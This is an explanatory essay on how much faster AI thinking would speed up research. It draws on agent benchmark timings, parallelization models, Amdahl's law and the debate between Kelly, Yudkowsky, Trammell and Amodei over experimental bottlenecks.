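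A test that measures the whole wait is *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives AI agents up to three hours for each of 77 computing tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median time on the tasks it solved was 24 minutes, against 141 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of the difference was that Astra needed fewer steps. It solved 22 tasks within 50 steps, and no model from another company solved more than ten. Astra also solved 34 of its 36 tasks in the first hour, so the next two hours added only two. A faster version of the same model would have finished sooner but probably wouldn't have solved many more. (Some agents stop early because they wrongly believe that they have finished, and extra speed wouldn't help with that either.)

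### Measuring the time to finish a task

Task time is a better measure of speed than tokens. It compares how long a person and a machine take to finish the same work to the same standard, and it should include failed attempts. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and a machine takes two hours per attempt but succeeds only once in four. The machine takes eight hours on average, so it is five times faster than the person, not twenty. If an expert has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the average rises to twelve hours and the speed-up falls to about 3.3 times.

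*MirrorCode*, from the research group Epoch AI, is one of the few tests that report times for both AI and people. A model must rebuild a complete program without seeing the original code and match its output exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, failing only one of 2,001 checks. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to seventeen weeks.

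With a 40-hour week, that is 80 to 680 hours of human work, so the model was between 6 and 49 times faster per hour worked. Measured by the calendar, it was between 24 and 204 times faster, because the engineer doesn't work nights or weekends. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of human time. The model may also have seen gotree's code in training, though Epoch AI doesn't think memorisation explains its results overall.

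Gotree is one of the MirrorCode tasks that AI has solved. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate of any model on the benchmark, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One run on a larger program took 19 days, or 456 hours, without human help. An engineer working 40 hours a week would need more than eleven weeks to put in as many hours. On jobs of that size, much of the machine's advantage in calendar time comes from running day and night.

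METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a lower figure for a broader range of software work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's contractors also had less background knowledge than someone doing the same work in their own job, so the human times are probably too long and the speed-up somewhat too large. (The "time horizon" in the title is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.)

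According to METR, agents finish sooner partly because they write faster, but largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write code correctly in one go and have less to look up. Some of the measured speed-up is therefore due to knowledge and skill, and that part isn't evidence of what running faster would do for a mind of fixed ability.

The advantage also depends heavily on the kind of task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on ordinary computer work, such as operating programs through their windows and menus. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were also easy for agents and 44.4% were hard for them. When agents had trouble, it was often because they misread the screen or acted at the wrong moment. Newer models are becoming faster and more successful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%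 on this benchmark at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes METR's finding that agents often solve simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. If that continued to hold, speed ratios measured on short tasks would overstate the speed-up in research, where difficult problems take most of the time.

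Speed-ups in research are also hard to measure with any benchmark, because we need to know how long people take. Either people must already have solved the problem, or somebody must guess. For an open question, we know how long specialists have worked on it without success, but that gives only a minimum.

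## Is one fast thinker worth more than many ordinary ones?

Extra chips are easier to turn into more copies of a model than into a faster one, so when current AI does years of work in days, the number of copies may matter as much as their speed. Premise 3 assumes that progress rises as researchers think faster, which leaves open whether the same amount of thinking would produce as much progress if it were spread over many copies.

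A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster than normal does a hundred years' thinking in one year. A hundred ordinary researchers also do a hundred years' thinking, but some duplicate each other's discoveries, some wait for results that others haven't finished, and all of them spend time keeping track of the others' work. The fast researcher could work through the group's hundred questions in turn, using whatever the earlier ones had taught. When each step of the reasoning depends on the one before, the group can't divide up the work, so it can't keep up with the fast researcher. The group's main advantage is variety, since a hundred people have different ideas and make different mistakes.

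### What a hundred researchers count for

Economists who model research often count N researchers as N to the power λ (lambda), a number that is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody's work overlaps and a hundred researchers count as a hundred. If λ is 0.5, they count as √100, or ten. Making everyone in the group think S times faster multiplies the total by S, since the overlaps and delays stay in proportion:

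effective research = S × N^λ

| λ | What 100 ordinary researchers count for | Ordinary researchers needed to match one who thinks 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4.6 million |

If λ is below 1, giving up some throughput for speed can be worthwhile. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory does equally well with 100 copies at normal speed or 25 at double speed, although the 25 do only half as much thinking in total. Anthropic's fast mode offers a similar choice, at twice the price for up to 2.5 times the speed. If the price is per token, a fixed budget pays for only a fifth as many copies at the full 2.5 times speed. By this formula, the trade is worth making if λ is below about 0.57.

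The feedback version of the argument also depends on λ, because better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth. In the economic models that the paper builds on, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of the AI population increases effective research by only 41%. A laboratory could instead use some of the saved computing power to run its models faster, and λ would not reduce the gain from that extra speed.

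### A ceiling on useful effort

The formula reduces the value of extra researchers but never makes them worthless. Even with λ = 0.5, a trillion researchers count as a million, so a laboratory with enough copies could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

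Trammell, who leads economic research at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second quantity to the standard model. "Parallelization technology" is whatever lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and put the results back together. A simulator that let engineers test many factory layouts at once would be an example, and so is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In simplified form,

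effective research = the smaller of (raw research effort, what parallelization technology can use)

If a laboratory's methods can use only a thousand researchers, a million will achieve no more than a thousand would. Better methods can raise that limit, but finding them is also research, and it too can use only a limited number of researchers.

Once AI does all AI research, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

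| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The standard models are right, and any explosion they predict goes ahead |
| Faster than the technology being researched, but slower than research effort | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

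Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of when it will come. Those forecasts extrapolate from periods when, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers and equipment usually limited research. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from the past, because research rarely reached it.

The ceiling has two sources. The first is that some steps in an experiment must happen in order. Training a model is a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once without making each one much shorter. The second is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and learn from one another's results. A single fast thinker avoids most of the second problem but still has to wait for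 experiments, unless faster chips speed those up too.

### Copies of the same mind

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn how a project works. A new copy of a model starts with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and can start with the same notes, so it immediately knows what the original knew. Copies can also exchange code and experimental records that other machines can read directly. Trammell thinks switching from people to machines could greatly raise the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but only once. After that, a growing population of copies could reach the new limit too.

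Another advantage of copies of a model is that they are all equally able. When a human field grows quickly, it has to hire less able people, which makes extra researchers look less useful than they would be if all were equally good. An estimate of λ from the history of human science could therefore be too low for AI.

But copies also share blind spots. Suppose a researcher can solve one in ten of the open problems in a field. If each copy had a separate one-in-ten chance at every problem, a hundred copies would solve nearly all of them. If every copy solved the same tenth, a hundred copies would solve no more than one copy would. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Developers could in principle train AIs that do research to differ more from one another than people do,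 though at present these AIs differ much less.

One fast thinker would have the same blind spots that many copies share, so those blind spots are no reason to prefer the fast thinker. A mind like Einstein's with a century to think might eventually notice its own mistakes, but it would have no one like Bohr to point them out. Blind spots do weaken any comparison between AI and a human field, whether the AI's advantage comes from speed or numbers. A thousand copies of an excellent researcher could be less useful than a thousand different people who are individually worse.

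### How progress grows with the number of agents

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, then see how far each group got. Fixing the time matters because progress can slow either when too many agents work at once or when the easy ideas run out. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether the ceiling had moved. Trammell suggests using the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. METR describes a public contest like this, where entrants try to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips.

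Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, did something very similar with other problems. They gave up to 100 copies of a small open model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up code for AI chips to formalising a mathematical proof, and a program scored every attempt. When the copies worked separately and only the best result counted, the benefit of adding more soon ran out. Fifty copies got 81–100% of the improvement that a hundred did. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

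μ + σ√(2 ln N)

so going from 100 agents to 10,000 increases the second term by only 41%.

Putting all the agents on one team did not solve the problem. On the four tasks with very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Agents tended to copy whichever solution was ahead. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best answer within ten minutes. The copying helped small teams but made large ones settle on one approach too early. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams and keeping the best team's result gave scores 8–30% higher than the single large team's on all four tasks. On the proof task, the best of ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best of 100 agents working separately scored 19.0.

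These results fit Trammell's idea that better organisation can raise the ceiling. So does *AReaL-RSI* (2026), in which agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles wrote faster code for AI chips than agents that worked separately or shared findings without specialised roles. But the drop between 64 and 100 agents is weak evidence of a general limit. Wang and colleagues tested each of the larger team sizes only one to five times, and the forum index that the biggest teams used listed only new and unread posts. More capable agents with better tools might have coped with working in a team of 100.

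*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) got better results with a stronger model and no manager. Agents claimed their own parts of the work, posted their findings and merged their code into a shared project. They had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without internet access. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024.

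The time each group took to reach the same score gives a rough idea of λ, though test scores can't be converted directly into research effort. Groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times faster, which implies a λ of about 0.4. If the same value held for larger groups, 1,024 agents would count for as much as one agent working sixteen times faster. This estimate comes from one program and a few widely spaced checkpoints, so the true figure could easily be quite different.

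We also have no reason to expect λ to be the same for every kind of work. Agents rebuilding a program can work on many parts separately, although Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents depended on one another's work, as they do in large software projects. In *AutoScientists* (2026), which tested groups of AI agents running scientific experiments, the largest group never did best. The paper recommends having no more agents run experiments than the available computing power can support. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks. They did no better at improving the training of a small language model, the task closest to Trammell's proposal.

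We often can't tell how much using many agents helped a large project, because nobody tries the same work with fewer. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI never attempted its 10,000-agent mathematics project with a single agent.

### More time for one agent

The comparison between a fast researcher and a group assumed that a mind keeps making progress as long as it keeps thinking, which is often false for current AI agents. On a machine learning task, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, the same total running time, raised the average by 5.4 points. An agent that ran twice as fast, with tools that kept up, would have reached 52.7 in six hours, so adding a second agent at ordinary speed helped more on this task than doubling the first one's speed would have.

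*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found the same slowdown in groups. On one programming-contest problem, parallel agents improved their average best score by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. Letting the agents communicate didn't prevent this, but clearing their sessions and starting again helped them find further improvements. This suggests that the agents got stuck in their earlier work while better solutions remained.

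*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, uses a formula in which time has no special advantage over numbers. It predicts a score out of 100 from the number of agents N and the time t they have:

score = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the data, but they chose a formula with diminishing returns in both t and N. Its good fit therefore supports diminishing returns but doesn't show that time and the number of agents are equivalent in general. The formula also has no fixed λ, because multiplying the number of agents helps less as the group grows.

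An AI that got stuck after six hours would get stuck after about four minutes if it ran a hundred times faster. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would not have this weakness, because it can do whatever a human mind can do, and people can make progress on a problem for decades. One fast mind is therefore worth more than many ordinary ones only if it can make good use of the extra time, and a test of a few hours cannot show whether a machine could make good use of a century.

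### The slow corporations thought experiment

No researcher thinks fifty times faster than an ordinary person, so we can't directly test what one would achieve. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) instead ask how much an AI company would lose if its staff were slower, and compare three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
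|---|---|---|---|
| Time for AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company that has hired rapidly | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

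The different lengths of time represent different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp's fifty years stand for a calendar year in which AI researchers think fifty times faster than people, and SlowCorp's week stands for a year in which the staff think about fifty times slower. The number of chips differs between companies so that each has the same total computing power.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times. Someone who thinks that slow staff would greatly hinder a company, but that fast staff would hardly help it, has to explain why the two cases differ.

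Almost all of AutomatedCorp's advantage in quantity of thought comes from speed. Greenblatt and Lifland use a λ of 0.7 for the increase from 800 to 4,000 staff, but only 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 to 200,000. Having fifty times as many people therefore multiplies effective research by only about three, while working fifty times as fast multiplies it by fifty. Together they multiply it by about 160, before accounting for the better staff. The guess of twenty is much lower, so it is already based on the assumption that the pace of progress will rise far less than the researchers' useful work.

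The comparison also leaves out some difficulties. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that developers have dealt with the blind spots that AI copies share. They also ask readers to ignore that SlowCorp could hardly fit a long training run into one week, while AutomatedCorp would seem to have fifty years for one.

The main objection is that slowing down and speeding up need not have symmetrical effects. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farm that would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Computing power could limit research as land limits the farm's harvest. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one. SlowCorp might have too few researchers to use its chips well, while AutomatedCorp's researchers might have more ideas than they could test.

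Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's balance between staff and chips is special. The computing power used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012, and the added power continued to be useful. But that growth was gradual, so researchers had time to change their methods. AutomatedCorp's staff would also have plenty of time to adapt, as they experience it, but thinking faster would not give them more chips.

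In their other reply, they imagine aliens who think fifty times slower than we do but have similar computers. The aliens could make the same comparison, and for them NormalCorp would be the automated company. They would be wrong to dismiss the benefits of faster staff. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that unless we have evidence that we are closer to the limit than the aliens are, we should expect speeding up to help about as much as slowing down would hurt.

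The earlier example of a question that takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of experiment shows what is wrong with this. If we thought fifty times slower, the answer would take 2,550 days instead of 100, or about 25 times longer. If we thought fifty times faster, it would take 51 days, only about twice as fast. For the aliens, thinking another fifty times slower would make the work take 49 times longer, and speeding up to our level would make it about 25 times faster. Assuming that a speed-up helps as much as an equal slowdown hurts, they would overestimate the benefit of speed by a factor of two, and we would overestimate it by a factor of thirteen. Their estimate is more accurate because thinking takes up 98% of their time on the question, compared with half of ours.

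## What happens when thinking speeds up but experiments do not?

How much a project gains from faster thinking depends on how much of its time goes into thinking. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers with many processors, and the formula is easy to derive for research. Suppose a project takes one year, and thinking makes up a share p of that time. If the thinking becomes s times faster, it takes only p/s years, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

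speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If thinking takes up 80% of a one-year project and becomes a thousand times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.0008 = 0.2008 years, about a fifth as long. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that, because the other 20% still takes about ten weeks.

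| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

To get at least half the benefit of thinking a thousand times faster, a field could spend no more than about 0.1% of its time, or roughly nine hours a year, on anything except thinking.

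The formula assumes that the rest of the work doesn't change. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of an AI that writes designs 20 times faster in a project where writing them takes a fifth of the time. The whole project becomes only 1.235 times as fast, but it would gain more if the AI also helped with debugging and checking. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) similarly argues that computers' work no longer has a fixed split between the part that speeds up and the part that doesn't.

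A laboratory can also use faster thinkers to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, mentions this possibility as Gustafson's law. While one experiment runs, fast thinkers can plan a hundred others. Each answer still takes nearly as long as before, but the laboratory gets more answers a year if it has enough equipment to run the experiments at the same time.

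In Yudkowsky's doubling series, any fixed wait in each doubling keeps the machines' speed from becoming infinite. If a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, cannot be shortened, doublings eventually come ten times as often as at the start. After ten years, the machines would have completed 32 doublings and become four billion times faster, if physics allowed it. Designers who kept thinking at human speed would have completed five doublings, for a 32-fold gain.

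However, infinitely many doublings could still fit into a finite time if the waiting shrinks too. If each new generation of chips let the designers cut the wait by 10%, the waits would total 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 years, and all the doublings would fit into 5.6 years. Whether there is a runaway therefore depends less on how long experiments take now than on whether they have a minimum duration.

### Thinkism

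The technology writer Kevin Kelly believes that much of science does have such minimums. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, is named for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. It criticizes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later has a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

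Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they represent, but researchers still have to check them against real cells and atoms, which do not speed up. In a later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, published on The Technium, Kelly adds that solving problems also takes experience and creativity.

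This is a strong argument against instant discovery, but it gives little indication of how large a speed-up to expect. Kelly suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science. If it were a fifth of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from infinitely fast thought to 25%. Yet Kelly also hopes AI will make discovery significantly faster, which would require it to change how scientists do the other four-fifths.

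In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines AI agents searching for a material that can survive extreme conditions. The agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to narrow them to forty. The laboratory chooses six to make but has enough instrument time to test only two. Faster agents could propose a million compositions, but the laboratory would still test only two.

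Capable agents would also get better at choosing what to test and interpreting the results, an objection DeBardeleben considers, but no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. Thinking without new measurements can also run out of material. DeBardeleben cites an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system generated hypotheses over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it was still finding new connections, but its new concepts were no longer getting further from its starting point.

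DeBardeleben makes an exception for mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where p is close to 1 and Kelly's objection has little force.

### How much can a fast thinker learn from three frames?

A better thinker might need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky argued for this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4.2 million bits, and people have ten years to study what turns out to be one frame of a video from another universe. After a few more frames, they understand much of that universe's physics. The whole story lasts three days for the aliens in that universe and half a billion years for the people, so the people are about 60 billion times faster.

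Yudkowsky argues that not even Einstein came close to using the available data efficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but thinks people fall far short of that limit. On average, one new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones. If the laws of physics fit into a program of 8,000 bits, a single photograph contains more than enough bits to specify them. *From AGI to ASI* describes an ideal reasoner, called AIXI, that reaches the highest possible data efficiency. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines can only approximate it.

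Counting bits is misleading because most of the bits in a photograph have nothing to do with the laws of physics. A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this objection in *could a superintelligence deduce*, a reply to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. A superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few video frames, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. But the two-thousandth frame would add almost nothing to what it had learned from the first twenty.

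The webcam also cannot detect the key effect in Newton's theory, the attraction between all masses. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of this because it omits a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The video would fit equally well with a steadily accelerating spaceship, or with ground that attracts everything for no reason. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

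Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would *think of* general relativity, while titotal mainly denies that it could have good reason to believe the theory. Both can be right, since thinking can produce a theory long before anyone has the data to choose it over its rivals. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers tested its prediction about the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse in 1919. If Einstein had thought a million times faster, he might have had the theory much earlier, but he would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test that prediction.

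Even in Yudkowsky's story, the people need data as well as time. After ten years of work on the first frame, they still have two leading theories. The first 128 bits of the second frame rule out one, and the third frame forces a major change to the other. They later learn more physics from the aliens' research papers, and they have to trick someone into mixing chemicals before they can build anything. Yudkowsky later treated the size of this bottleneck as a question to investigate. The topics listed in *New report*, which announces *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, include how far the need to sense and manipulate the world would hold back faster thinkers.

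### The smallest number of experiments

For some kinds of question, mathematicians can calculate how many experiments even a perfect reasoner would need. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) studied how to find out which of N variables cause which others. In each experiment, the researcher sets some variables to random values and watches how the rest respond.

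A researcher who can randomise only one of N variables at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. Randomising half of the variables at once reduces this to about log₂(N) + 1. To find the direction of cause between two variables, the researcher has to randomise one while leaving the other alone. The first experiment does this for every pair with one variable in each half. The next splits both halves again, and so on, until every pair has been on opposite sides at least once. The total includes one round of observation in which nothing is randomised.

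For 1,024 variables, the better method needs 11 experiments instead of 1,023. If each took a month and the researcher ran them one after another, the work would take 11 months instead of 85 years. This is a huge reward for good thinking, and it supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument. But in the worst case, nobody can manage with ten, however intelligent they are or however long they think. (With enough equipment, the researcher could run all eleven in the same month, because the plan doesn't depend on the results.)

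The theorem assumes no hidden causes, no feedback loops, and enough data from each experiment to know exactly which variables are related. Living cells are full of feedback loops, so biologists shouldn't expect to get by with so few experiments.

AI systems also do not yet make the best use of the experiments they run. The British research funding agency ARIA put AI scientists into five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature, and gave them simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to find the laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three out of five in any of three attempts.

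The instruments were software, so the AI scientists never had to wait for a cell to divide or a crystal to grow. They missed laws because they chose the wrong experiments or drew the wrong conclusions, and better thinking would have helped. ARIA, which published the results in June 2026, also found that scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. Stronger models have come out since then.

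### Can experiments speed up too?

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that how long an experiment takes often depends on the experimenter's skill. Someone studying how to make chips may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from much smaller and quicker experiments, perhaps using nanotechnology. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that some experiments may be impossible to shorten, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month, and that nobody can say in advance which ones.

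Loosemore and Goertzel mainly argue that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were already as fast as possible. Research organisations are short of good scientists, and if they had more, some of the extra scientists would surely invent faster experimental methods. Loosemore and Goertzel add that companies complain about the cost of researchers, not about how slowly natural processes run. They conclude that any limits on the speed of experiments are probably still far away, and that a thousandfold increase in intelligence is likely to come before those limits matter.

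The coincidence argument gives a convincing reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show that experiments could become a thousand times faster. Under Amdahl's law, they would have to become nearly that fast for research to speed up a thousandfold. A shortage of scientists and slow experiments can also hold back research at the same time. A well-run laboratory spends money on both staff and equipment until another dollar would help about equally in either place, so it would be no coincidence if both were limiting its progress.

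Whether an experiment can speed up depends on what makes it slow. Genome sequencing became thousands of times cheaper within a couple of decades because the slow part was reading the DNA, and better machines could read it faster. Testing whether a drug makes mice live longer is harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait for the mice to age and die. Better instruments might detect ageing sooner, but researchers would first need evidence that the early signs predict how long the mice will live.

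Simulations have a similar problem, although they don't have to be perfect to be useful. DeBardeleben points out that researchers can use a simulation they have tested against reality to reject many bad candidates before anyone uses a real instrument. Laboratories in which agents choose and run experiments could also save time, but mainly in fields with standard samples and procedures. They would save much less time in research that depends on rare events or on a few very large facilities.

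### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei argues that such a system would not transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, that a shortage of data and social obstacles would leave it with little to contribute.

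Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and research that lacks something else it needs may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five factors that could limit what more intelligence achieves.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What more intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate | New methods could replace some animal experiments with work on cells |
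| Lack of data | Particle physicists have more theories than they can test | Engineers could build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements | Trials could become simpler or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

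Chaotic systems show how quickly returns can diminish. Small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise by only about twenty.

Amodei expects most of the other limits to weaken over time as AI finds ways around them. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times more often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

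His evidence is that the same few people often make several such discoveries, and that many could have come earlier. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists knew of this system in the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The example is weakened by the fact that biologists had found the DNA sequences by then, but didn't show by experiment that they provided immunity until 2007. Missed opportunities are also easier to spot once we know which ideas worked.

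Faster thinking alone could not make biology progress ten times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, researchers who thought a hundred times faster would speed up their work tenfold only if waiting for experiments took up no more than about 9% of the original time. Amodei says that experiments on animals can take months and those on people often take years. His forecast therefore depends on better methods and on running many projects at once.

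Running projects side by side also explains how Amodei can be open, in the essay, to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. If every new treatment needs five rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and depending on the last, no amount of intelligence could deliver a treatment before the end of the fifth year, but a thousand could arrive together then.

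Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with ten times the effect would need about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

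Some of the delay in trials comes from recruiting patients rather than from biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*, reports Anthropic's claim that enrolment problems delay up to 80% of trials. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable patients, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests. But measuring five-year survival will still take five years. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote about ageing, where he says that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone being able to tell yet.

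Amodei has kept to roughly the same forecast since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the risks of AI, he repeats his definition of powerful AI. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* describes a November 2026 video for investors in which he says four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the earliest date the original essay gave, that essay's range would end at about the same time.

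According to Jiemian News' *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), Amodei said in September 2026 that curing most diseases within five to ten years was possible if AI could contribute to every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition matters because, by Amdahl's law, the stages AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If AI made nine-tenths of the work on a drug a hundred times faster but left a year-long trial unchanged, the drug would still take more than a year.

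## What have machines achieved in single fields where they work faster than people?

Research on board games, mathematics and software seldom has to wait for slow experiments. A player learns who has won as soon as the game ends, and a computer can check a finished proof in hours. If faster thinking speeds up progress anywhere, it should do so in these fields. Machines have already done work there in days or weeks that would have taken people years. But most of these results also needed many agents, and several started from a proof that people had already found.

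### Three days of Go

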